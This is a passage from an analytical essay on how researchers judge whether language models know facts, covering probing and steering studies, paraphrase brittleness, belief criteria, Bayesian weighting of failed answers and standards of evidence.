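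Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering its activations and checking how the output changes, a technique called steering. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) used probes to read whether a model treated its own answer as correct. The readings predicted whether the model would retract the answer, even when they didn't match the facts. Steering towards "incorrect" made retractions much more common, and steering towards "correct" suppressed them. This is good evidence that the model uses the state, although steering can also push a model into states it would never reach on its own.

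### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to ask whether models hold more facts than they express. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For one question, the score is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

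A random ranking gives a K of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1. K depends on how the researcher scores the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. Internal scores can use activations. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

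In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on other questions that shared no people or things with the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the test answers from its training.

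One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2 9B's candidate answers as percentages.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 98.0 | 46.5 |
| Volvo | Yes | 1.2 | 92.6 | 8.0 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.1 | 98.0 | 6.5 |
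| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 24.5 | 2.8 |
| BMW | No | 76.1 | 94.1 | 2.4 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.2 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranks higher in three of them by the probability of producing it, in five by the "True" score and in all eight by the probe. Yet the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50 per cent chance of being right, and "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group". A perfect K therefore doesn't mean that the model's internal state clearly identifies the answer.

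Across the three models, K was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma, 48 for Mistral and 14 for Llama. For the larger Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 per cent in a smaller test with 200 samples per question. Asking the model whether an answer was correct was always the best external method, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. So some knowledge that seems hidden when a model has to produce an answer shows up when it only has to check one.

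On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on about a sixth of these questions (9 per cent of the total). Chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases. A random ranking would do as well if each question had only five different wrong answers, but a thousand attempts at an obscure question probably produce many more.

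The probe's training doesn't suggest an easy shortcut either. Its correct examples were the answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, and its incorrect examples came from random sampling. If the probe had only learned to prefer probable answers, it would have ranked the added answers low.

But the probe's task is easier than the model's, because the probe scores an answer that someone has supplied. A model that reads "Volvo Buses" next to "Volvo B58" may recognise a good match without having been able to retrieve it, just as Elga and Rayo's Jack recognises his neighbour's name but can't produce it. Gekhman and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that the model has knowledge it can use to recognise an answer, but weaker evidence that it already contained the complete answer.

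### What happens when the text becomes unfamiliar

Gekhman and colleagues' definition of knowledge averages over all paraphrases of a question, but they used only one wording of each question to save computation. Their results therefore don't show whether another wording would have produced the missing answers, or whether the internal ranking would have held under that wording.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied how internal signals of truth respond to changes in the text. They altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, and putting them into Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). They tested ten models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. They trained new probes for each altered version, so a low score could not simply mean that a probe trained on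 the original text had failed on the altered text.

Haller and colleagues measured how well a probe separates true from false statements by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. A model that gives every token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20.

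On simple statements in their original form, linear and non-linear probes of Llama 3.1 8B and a method that asked the model whether each statement was true all had an AUC of at least 0.96. All three did worse as perplexity rose. The non-linear probe's AUC also fell as perplexity rose on the other datasets, where it had started between 0.75 and 0.98. Limiting the test to MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly raised the AUC but didn't slow the decline. The model's internal signal of truth may therefore be sensitive to the form of the text even on benchmark questions it gets right.

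The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a standardised slope, where a more negative number means a steeper fall. With the non-linear probe, the slopes ranged from −0.07 (almost flat) for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. A fully standardised slope of this kind cannot go below −1, so they must have used some other scale. They also report both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and benchmark.

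Unfamiliarity doesn't explain every result, since translation lowered the non-linear probe's AUC on the simple statements without measurably raising perplexity. Negation affected neither AUC nor perplexity. Haller and colleagues had trained new probes on the negated statements, so they suggest that the earlier failures with negation came from the probes and not from the models' representations.

None of these changes is an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that unusual paraphrases are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Their experiment is good evidence that damaged or strangely ordered text weakens internal signals of truth, but much weaker evidence about the slightly clumsy sentence that produced the answer "Hamburg".

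A weaker signal may also mean that the information has moved to other tokens, since Haller and colleagues' probes read only the last token of each statement. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes that read single tokens were close to chance at predicting the final answer from a model's written reasoning, while probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded. Typos might spread information over more tokens without destroying it.

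### Changing what counts as true

Truth judgements can also shift when the statements around them change. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen models with statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

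In one experiment, they retrained probes with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, then counted the real truths that the probes no longer classed as true. As a control, they did the same with random numbers in place of activations. In the other experiment, they put 100 of the fictional or invented statements in the prompt before asking the model about a real truth. The table shows the percentage of tested real truths that changed from accepted to not accepted.

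| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Probe, random numbers | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Medical uses | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Word definitions | 32.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material destabilises models' beliefs more than familiar fiction does. The prompting results support this, though the difference is small for medical uses. The probe results should be read more cautiously, because retraining a probe doesn't change the model. The model's activations for a true statement stay the same, so it has not given up a belief. The 32.7 per cent figure shows that true and invented definitions look similar inside the models, so a probe retrained to accept the invented ones has trouble still accepting the true ones. For cities, invented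 statements disrupted the probe hardly more than random numbers did.

The results for cities suggest a gap between internal states and answers. The models accepted 61 per cent of the true statements about cities before seeing any invented statements, and stopped accepting about three in five of those afterwards. Very few of the statements that the probes had classified as true changed classification. However, the probes used activations from each statement on its own, without the 100 invented ones before it. Probing the activations with the invented statements in context would show whether the internal signal had changed along with the answer.

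### Whether the findings conflict

Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models hold more knowledge internally than they express in their answers is compatible with Haller and colleagues' finding that internal signals of truth are fragile. Suppose a probe ranks 90 per cent of answer pairs correctly under a familiar wording and 70 per cent under an unfamiliar one, while the best external score falls from 75 to 55 per cent. The model has hidden knowledge under both wordings because the probe outperforms the external score each time, but the accuracy of its internal ranking still depends on the wording.

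Some of Haller and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. On the simple statements, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −0.64 when they asked the model directly, compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes, so the internal signal was fragile, but less so than the answers. The pattern may not hold for larger models, since the non-linear probe's decline was much steeper in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while answers to the direct question became slightly more robust with size.

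*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) tested twelve models on stories about people's beliefs. Probes sometimes recovered a correct prediction that the model had failed to give, but the representations they read were sensitive to the prompt. Steering could correct some of the wrong answers.

The findings conflict with the simple view that the fact stays unchanged inside the model and only the output goes wrong. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, but it computes its activations anew for each prompt. A probe reads those activations, so it can detect only what one particular wording has retrieved. If it finds nothing, the fact may be missing from the weights, or the wording may have failed to retrieve it.

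Combining the two designs would show how often rewording disrupts retrieval and how often it disrupts a later step. Researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly in only some wordings and calculate the internal ranking separately for each wording. If the ranking stayed correct when the answer went wrong, the fault would lie somewhere between the internal state and the output. If both went wrong, the wording would have affected retrieval itself.

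### Criteria for a belief-like state

A stable signal that predicts truth may still not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a varying degree. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against these criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, using linear probes on layers and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

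| Criterion | What it requires | Mendozza and Søgaard's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Readings are logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is reworded | Moderate |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | Met when the probes' training data were diverse |
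| Use | The model relies on the state, in the way it would on a belief, to produce its output | Steering reliably changed behaviour |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Researchers can train probes only on settled facts, which have other things in common, such as being easy to check online or widely believed in the West. A probe could detect one of these properties instead of truth and be just as accurate. It could also be coherent, since widely believed statements can be as consistent with each other as true ones.

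Uniformity across subjects helps because a property that coincides with truth in one subject may not in another. But Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for cities and for numbers would still be tracking truth, though researchers would find it hard to read.

Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. To test whether the model uses its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", a researcher shifts that state from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. This is a better test than asking the model whether umbrellas keep people dry, because it shows that the state affects a decision that depends on the fact.

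Mendozza and Søgaard's results make it harder to claim that models contain nothing resembling beliefs. But their results were only moderate on coherence, the most relevant criterion for fragile answers. If rewording the question changes both the answer and the internal reading from Berlin to Hamburg, the internal state is not coherent on that fact, however accurate it is on average.

### The case for starting with behaviour

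Friedman and Duede doubt that such methods can identify beliefs without extensive evidence about the model's behavior. One of their arguments concerns acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose without necessarily believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent. Acceptance guides what she says, has to be fairly consistent and can extend to many subjects, so it could meet much the same criteria as belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake, so a researcher would have to change both the evidence and the stakes to tell them apart.

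Elga and Rayo describe divided information, where different situations bring out different beliefs. If a model's information is divided in this way, a probe applied in one situation will miss the beliefs that only other situations bring out.

Friedman and Duede also draw a parallel with neuroscience, using an example from Krakauer and colleagues (2017). Certain fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Neuroscientists had studied how these fish respond to signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed in the earlier experiments. Researchers who train probes on lists of tidy statements could be missing something similar about models in conversation.

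*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's beliefs from its responses to several prompts, without examining its internal states. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. After tests on kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, it concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models will do.

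Herrmann and Levinstein point out that models and people offer different kinds of evidence. People's actions reveal a good deal about their beliefs, but until recently nobody could examine their brains in any detail. With a model, researchers can record every activation, change it and run the same prompt again. Suppose a model answers Berlin to one wording of a question and Hamburg to another. Its activations could look quite different if it had stored the fact but failed to output it once than if it had guessed both times.

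A researcher can also use probes across contexts, taking a reading each time she raises the stakes, adds evidence or continues the conversation. Friedman and Duede's examples are strong evidence against drawing conclusions from a single narrow set of statements, but much weaker evidence against using probes in this way. They accept that internal methods may produce important results, and deny only that these can make up most of the account.

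Methods that examine a model's internal states already depend on its behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, because they needed cases where it probably knew the answer. Steering, too, counts as evidence only because it changes the model's behaviour.

### Reading the state behind a wrong answer

When a model correctly answers Berlin to one wording of a question but Hamburg to another, examining its internal states can help locate the failure. Suppose a probe trained on other facts ranks Berlin first under both wordings, and strengthening the state it detects changes the model's answer from Hamburg to Berlin. Then the model had usable information that its original answer did not express, perhaps because another learned mechanism interfered. This would be much better evidence of concealed competence than a correct answer to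 a third wording, which could be another lucky guess.

If Hamburg ranks first under the second wording, the information was lost internally as well when the wording changed. The model may still have partial knowledge of the fact. If the probe cannot separate Berlin from other large German cities under either wording, the correct answer looks more like a false success. That conclusion is safe only if the same probe works on facts the model gets right in every wording. Otherwise, the probe itself may be faulty.

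For now, such readings do little for the person asking the question. She can't see a commercial chatbot's activations, and even a developer who can see them will often find no correct answer among those the model generates. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, taking the most probable token at each step gave an average accuracy of 21.2 per cent. Letting the probe pick from each model's 1,000 answers raised this only to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy reached 32.0 per cent when they added correct answers that the models had never produced, but doing that requires already knowing the answer.

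## Standards of evidence for saying that a model knows something

Most people who want to find out what a model knows can examine only its answers. The distinction between competence and performance makes those answers hard to interpret. If a model can know something and still answer wrongly, someone who claims that it knows can blame every wrong answer on the wording, the format or the earlier conversation, and no wrong answer can count against the claim. This is the main objection to the distinction, and Larsen raised it about research on conservation.

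Psychologists nevertheless had good reasons not to take failures at face value. Around 1970, many American psychologists attributed the low test scores of poor and minority children to intellectual deficits that began at home. Cole and Bruner (1971), in *Cultural Differences and Inferences About Psychological Processes*, challenged this view with an example from the linguist William Labov. A Black interviewer from the neighbourhood talked to a Black eight-year-old in a setting designed to be unthreatening, and the boy answered in monosyllables. The interviewer later visited him at home with one of the boy's friends and some potato chips, lay down on the floor and raised taboo subjects in dialect, and the boy joined in excitedly. Someone who had seen only the first interview could easily have concluded that he had poor language skills.

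Cole and Bruner argued that a single instance of a grammatical form can be enough to show that a speaker has mastered it. They called failure to produce the form "mute" because another situation might bring it out. As a general rule, this would mean that one correct answer is enough to show that a model knows something, even if it fails when the question is reworded. But they also called it an oversimplification to treat poor performance as irrelevant. A child may have a skill and still be at a disadvantage if it doesn't appear where he needs it. They complained that the usual idea of competence is "situation blind", and wanted psychologists to study which situations bring a skill out.

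Chandler and Chapman's *Criteria for Competence* (1991) opens with chapters by the psychologists Chandler, Overton and Meacham on what "competence" should mean. According to the introduction to these chapters, *Metatheoretical Issues*, they differ in important details but all oppose treating competence as a "hidden mechanical cause" inside the person. One danger of doing so is circular reasoning, where a child is said to pass because she has the competence, but the only evidence that she has it is that she passed.

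This objection has less force for language models, because researchers can sometimes find and alter the mechanism that produces an answer. Where they haven't, a claim of hidden competence is best understood as a prediction that the model will succeed once a particular obstacle is removed. That prediction can be wrong, so it doesn't excuse every failure.

### Naming the obstacle and varying it

Anyone who blames a failure on an auxiliary demand should name the demand, vary it while keeping the rest of the task the same, and show that performance changes with it. The demand must also be separate from the ability under test, as Millière and Rathkopf require. Otherwise, removing it makes the test easier but not fairer.

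Cole and Bruner describe a memory experiment in which recall depended on how the material was presented. Researchers read Kpelle rice farmers in Liberia a list of twenty words from four familiar categories and asked them to recall it, repeating this five times. The farmers remembered about nine to eleven words, didn't group them by category and hardly improved with repetition, whereas Americans above the fifth grade improved a great deal. Offering rewards, changing the lists, showing the farmers the objects and adding more trials had little effect. But when the researchers put the same items into folk stories or grouped them explicitly, the farmers' recall improved greatly.

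The attempts that made little difference are also informative, because they count against several plausible explanations, such as low motivation. The researchers concluded that remembering disconnected material out of context takes specific skills, and that differences in these skills explained the farmers' original scores.

Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate an obstacle for language models with the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that models receive the word as tokens instead of letters. A researcher could test this by putting spaces between the letters, so that the model receives them separately. If it then counts correctly, in this word and others, the tokens were probably the obstacle. If it still miscounts, anyone defending the claim that it knows how to count letters needs another explanation for the errors.

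Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separately varied two things that might make a problem harder, its length and its wording. Their program puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a line and describes each neighbouring pair in a sentence such as "Amy is in front of Bob". It then shuffles the sentences and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version describes the same line but rewrites some or all of the sentences in the opposite direction, as in "Bob is behind Amy".

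Reshuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewriting every sentence in the opposite direction lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Sentence order is therefore a poor excuse for these models' failures. Reversed phrasing is a better one, but it is doubtful whether it counts as an auxiliary demand, because knowing that "behind" is the opposite of "in front of" is part of understanding order.

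False information, as used in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, is a useful control when researchers test an excuse for a model's failure by supplying the missing information. If a model does better with false information than with none, the content can't be what helped. The extra text may have pointed the model towards the right steps.

### How much one failure should count

How much a failure counts against knowledge depends on how often a model that has the knowledge would fail the same question. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model has answered a question correctly once, and we think it equally likely that it knows the fact and that it doesn't. We then reword the question. A model without the knowledge fails the rewording 70 per cent of the time and gets it right by luck the rest of the time. If the model fails, then by Bayes' rule

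P(knows, given a failure) = f / (f + 0.70)

where f is the chance that a model with the knowledge would fail. If the rewording is easy to follow and f is 5 per cent, one failure lowers the probability of knowledge from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the rewording adds a demand that raises f to 30 per cent, the same failure lowers it only to 30 per cent.

| Chance that a model with the knowledge fails | Probability of knowledge after a failure | Probability of knowledge after a success |
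|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 76% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row represents a defender who excuses every failure on the grounds that a model with the knowledge would fail as often as a model without it. If so, the two models would also succeed equally often, and a correct answer would not be evidence of knowledge either.

Researchers can estimate f by applying the same kind of rewording to facts that the model gives correctly in every other wording. If the model fails on 30 of 100 such facts, 30 per cent is a reasonable first estimate. That estimate may be too low for obscure facts, because a model that barely retrieves a fact in a plain sentence probably has more trouble with a clumsy one.

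Several failures are stronger evidence against knowledge than one only if they have different causes, so ten paraphrases that share an awkward construction may provide little more evidence than one. If one failure lowers the probability of knowledge from 50 to 30 per cent, three independent failures would lower it to about 7 per cent (0.3³ divided by the sum of 0.3³ and 0.7³). But if all three rewordings contain the same double negative, and any model that fails one fails them all, the probability stays at 30 per cent after the second and third failures.

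### Tests and what they rule out

Very different systems can produce the same answers, so *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats successful output as only part of the evidence for a competence. It proposes building systems that lack the competence but can match a model's score. Researchers can also use this idea to choose tests, by asking what kind of program would pass each one without the knowledge.

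| Test | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent tasks | An effect of one task's format | A shortcut that works on all of them |
| Paraphrases checked for equivalence | Dependence on one wording | Always giving the most common answer |
| Matched items whose correct answer changes | A preference for one answer | A cue that changes along with the answer |
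| Questions about the fact's consequences | An isolated link between a phrase and an answer | Temporary acceptance of the fact |
| New cases | Memory of particular items | A method that works only on similar cases |
| Equal instructions for people and models | A difference in preparation | Different past experience |

Results from independent tasks should agree when the tasks measure the same thing. Psychologists call this convergent validity, and they also look for discriminant validity, which means that a test distinguishes one ability from another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges experiments on AI systems by both standards, and also by whether they cover every relevant aspect of what they are meant to measure and whether their findings hold in other settings. If models that do well on a test of capital cities also do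 well when planning visits to embassies, that is good evidence about their knowledge of geography, unless their scores correlate just as strongly with their ability to follow formatting instructions.

Checking that paraphrases are equivalent is easier when a program writes them. Jiang and Zhai's program generates both versions of a problem from the same line of people, so both must have the same correct answer. Faghih and colleagues paraphrased ordinary questions without that guarantee, so they needed filters and human checks. However, the program's sentences are much more uniform than anything users would write.

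Matched items with different correct answers serve the same purpose as Light and Gilmour's toy fields, where "the same" was sometimes wrong. Jiang and Zhai made "yes" correct for half of their questions. When they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78 per cent of the questions in the original version, and its accuracy fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent. If "yes" had always been correct, this bias would have looked like skill. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave matching answers to 57 per cent of the paired questions that used "in front of" and "behind", but on average its preference for one answer could explain all of that agreement.

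#### Consequences of the fact

A model that knows a fact should be able to use it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with false facts they had implanted in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks asked for the baking temperature of a cake, but a model that believed the false fact should respond to them differently.

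The results depended on the method used to implant the fact. Directly editing the model's weights often changed its answers about one aspect of the fact without affecting the rest. Prompting the model to accept the fact affected related answers, but the model often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it. The effects of training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true usually survived both tests, although facts that contradicted basic science were less stable. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

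The prompted models reasoned correctly from claims they had accepted only for the length of a conversation, so correct reasoning from a claim is not enough to establish belief. Implanted falsehoods can't be knowledge, but the researchers controlled what each model learned, which makes the experiment a good check on whether such tests detect more than repetition.

*Illusions of Confidence?* tests a model's knowledge of real facts by also asking about their neighbours. For the fact that Marcelo Viana was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, a neighbouring question might be about the rest of Viana's career. The paper's 2,000 facts average 7.84 neighbours each. A fact scores highly if the model is usually right about both it and its neighbours.

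The paper then selected facts that the model had given correctly in all 30 of its sampled answers and tested the model on them under pressure, for example by showing it other AI agents that agreed on a wrong answer. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16.0 percentage points on the 35 per cent of facts with the best neighbour scores, and by 25.7 points on the 35 per cent with the worst. In a preliminary test on a different model, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent on 995 facts that it had also given correctly 30 times out of 30, so asking the same question repeatedly is evidently a poor substitute for asking different questions.

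Neighbouring facts are not always consequences, though. A person can know who held an office without knowing anything else about them, and facts with familiar neighbours may already be better known. Failure on a real consequence can also mislead. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how models that can name a celebrity's parent often can't name the celebrity when given the parent. If the prompt states the fact, they reverse it easily. They can therefore use the relation in both directions, and the difficulty lies in how they store or retrieve what they learned in training.

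#### New cases and equal preparation

Tests with new cases can show that a model has learned less than it seems to have. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on lines described with pairs of words other than "in front of" and "behind" until it was right every time. On the omitted pair, its accuracy in the original version stayed between 54.5 and 56.4 per cent, compared with 55.6 before training. If they had not tested that pair, they might have concluded that the model had mastered ordering. A different method, which rewarded correct and consistent answers, raised accuracy on the omitted pair to 81.2 per cent.

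New cases also need to differ from familiar ones in relevant ways. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. It would presumably have done well on more journeys of the same kind, but its performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unusual detours. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from its predictions also contained many impossible streets.

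Comparisons between people and models require equal preparation, such as the worked examples Lampinen gave models to match people's training. The wording doesn't have to be identical. Labov, in a passage that Cole and Bruner quote, called it absurd to think that asking everyone the same question gives them the same stimulus. The choice of task can also favour one side. Kpelle farmers were better than Yale students at estimating how many cups of rice were in a bowl, and their lead grew with the amount of rice, but the students were better at judging distances. Cole and Bruner thought neither result showed a superior underlying ability to measure.

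### Matching the standard to the claim

Cole and Bruner's standard of evidence seems to conflict with Jiang and Zhai's mostly because they are trying to show different things. Cole and Bruner want to know whether a speaker can do something at all, so one success can establish a competence and a failure leaves the question open. Jiang and Zhai want to know whether a model applies a rule correctly throughout a whole family of problems. A single failure therefore violates their condition for competence, and no finite number of successes can establish that the model meets it.

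A single unaided success may be enough to show that a model can do something, if neither chance nor a leaked answer plausibly explains it. A valid proof of a previously unproved theorem meets that standard, but a correct "yes" does not, because the model could have guessed it. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually be right. When the claim is that a model knows a fact, the model may have learned the answer in training, but the prompt should not contain it.

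A claim that a model knows something should also specify which system it describes. If a model solves a problem only with access to a code interpreter, the result supports a claim about the model and the interpreter together.

Relying on a model's answers takes much more evidence. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves nine of ten tasks at least once in four attempts, but none on all four. The model can do those nine tasks, but nobody could safely rely on it for any of them without checking its work. Likewise, someone who will ask a question once, in their own words, needs a model with high all-correct accuracy over the kinds of wording they might use.

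Testing a few wordings of a question can't establish that a model answers it with high reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses the rule that if a model never succeeds in n attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3/n, which is about 2.3 per cent for 128 attempts. The same rule applies to failures, so a model that answers 60 randomly chosen wordings without an error probably fails on fewer than 5 per cent of such wordings. After ten wordings without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

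How reliable a model's answers must be depends on how much harm an error would do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no accuracy threshold suits every purpose, and that the evidence required should depend on the claim, the severity of errors, who they harm, whether they are reversible and what the alternatives are. It recommends setting the standard before testing where possible. Otherwise, a company could see which wordings its model fails on and then dismiss them as wordings nobody uses.

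To support a claim that a model understands something, there must be a principle to understand, and the model must apply it to new cases and distinguish cases that look alike but have different answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is a fact, not a concept, because no general rule follows from it. Testing for transfer to new cases therefore suits haiku or conservation but hardly suits a date, where it is better to test whether the model gets the date's consequences right.

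GPT-4.1's results on Jiang and Zhai's problems support a stronger claim about short lines of people than about long ones. With up to 128 people in line, its accuracy on the original version was at least 94 per cent, so it can clearly answer such questions. With 1,024 people, that accuracy fell to 77.5 per cent, and it answered both versions correctly only 56.8 per cent of the time. Independent answers at its average accuracy on the two versions would both have been correct about 53 per cent of the time. Getting one version right therefore made it only slightly more likely to get the other right, and it is too unreliable to depend on for lines of that length.

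Even GPT-4.1's results on short lines don't show that it can combine comparisons. The person at the front appears in only one sentence, always as the one in front, so a model can answer by finding that sentence and ignoring the rest. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their questions allow this shortcut. Bryant and Trabasso ruled out the same shortcut by asking children about sticks from the middle of the series.

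Evidence from inside a model can strengthen a claim of understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish what a model does, what its activations represent and whether it uses those representations. One of their best examples is a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, and when researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. Few other claims about models' understanding have support of all three kinds, and most of the evidence comes from behaviour alone.

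### The claim that one fragile answer supports

When completing a sentence about who made DirectX, BERT ranked Microsoft second after "developed by" and only narrowly first after "created by". A single result that changes with the wording may establish little about what the model knows.

BERT chose from a whole vocabulary, so blind chance is an unlikely explanation for Microsoft's high ranking. But BERT might rank Microsoft highly after "created by" whatever the product. To find out, researchers could replace DirectX with Photoshop, which Adobe makes, or PlayStation, which Sony makes. They could also ask which company's operating system DirectX was written for. Until they have done something like this, the strongest claim that the two answers support is roughly the following:

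BERT is not a reliable source for who makes DirectX. It ranked Microsoft first or second under the two wordings tried, but these results do not show whether its ranking depended on the name DirectX.

This claim leaves open all three readings of the result: concealed competence, false success and partial knowledge. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking, in such cases, whether the same action would be justified under each possibility. Someone who wants a list of software makers should check BERT's answer or use another source, whichever reading is correct. But a researcher who wants to know whether BERT stored the fact still has to work out which reading is correct.

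If BERT named Adobe for Photoshop and Sony for PlayStation after "created by", but often went wrong after "developed by", it would seem to have information about who makes what that the first wording retrieves better than the second. If it named Microsoft for every product, its correct answer about DirectX would not show that it knew who makes DirectX.

### Cost and fairness

Tests like these take a lot of work. *Illusions of Confidence?* sampled 30 answers to each main question and 10 to each neighbouring one, or about 108 answers per fact. For 2,000 facts, that comes to about 217,000 answers from each model, not counting the tests under pressure. Human experts also had to check the questions. It is impossible to use this method to test everything a model might know.

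Most claims don't need every test. Someone who claims only that a model can answer one wording of a question needs little more than the answer and some reason to rule out luck. For broader claims, researchers can test a random sample of facts and report how often the model passes, without deciding whether it knows each one. They can also start with the test most likely to change the conclusion. For example, a few questions about Canberra and Ankara would reveal more about whether a model just names famous cities than another fifty paraphrases about Berlin. When further testing is impractical, people can make a weaker claim.

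The other common complaint is that these standards are stricter than the ones we apply to people. It is fair to ask for more direct evidence about a model when we have less background evidence about it. If a stranger says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, we normally accept that she knows it without asking again in other words, because we know a lot about how people learn and forget such facts. Few people who say Berlin would say Hamburg a minute later because the question was slightly reworded. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* similarly argues that a short exam works for people only because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

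We also require stronger evidence that people know something when more depends on the answer. A correct reply in conversation may convince us that someone knows how to treat a burn, but a hospital requires qualifications. The standards help prevent unfair conclusions about models as well as expose their weaknesses, since a model that seems incapable can succeed once it gets the same instructions as its comparison group, or once testers identify what is getting in its way.

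It is fair to object to a standard that requires something irrelevant to the claim. Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model lacks a competence because it succeeds in a different way from people. A model with a general method for addition would be competent at it even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not. Researchers should therefore test for a method that works across cases, whether or not it resembles a human one.

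A demand for perfection is also too strict. Taken literally, Jiang and Zhai's condition requires correct answers throughout the whole family of problems. Nobody meets that condition for addition, because everyone makes occasional slips, and the distinction between competence and performance exists partly to allow for them. Most people would also make mistakes if they had to search through 1,023 shuffled sentences. A fairer test of competence would give people the same problems and compare their errors with the model's. But the model's errors matter just as much to someone deciding whether to rely on its answers, even if people make them too.
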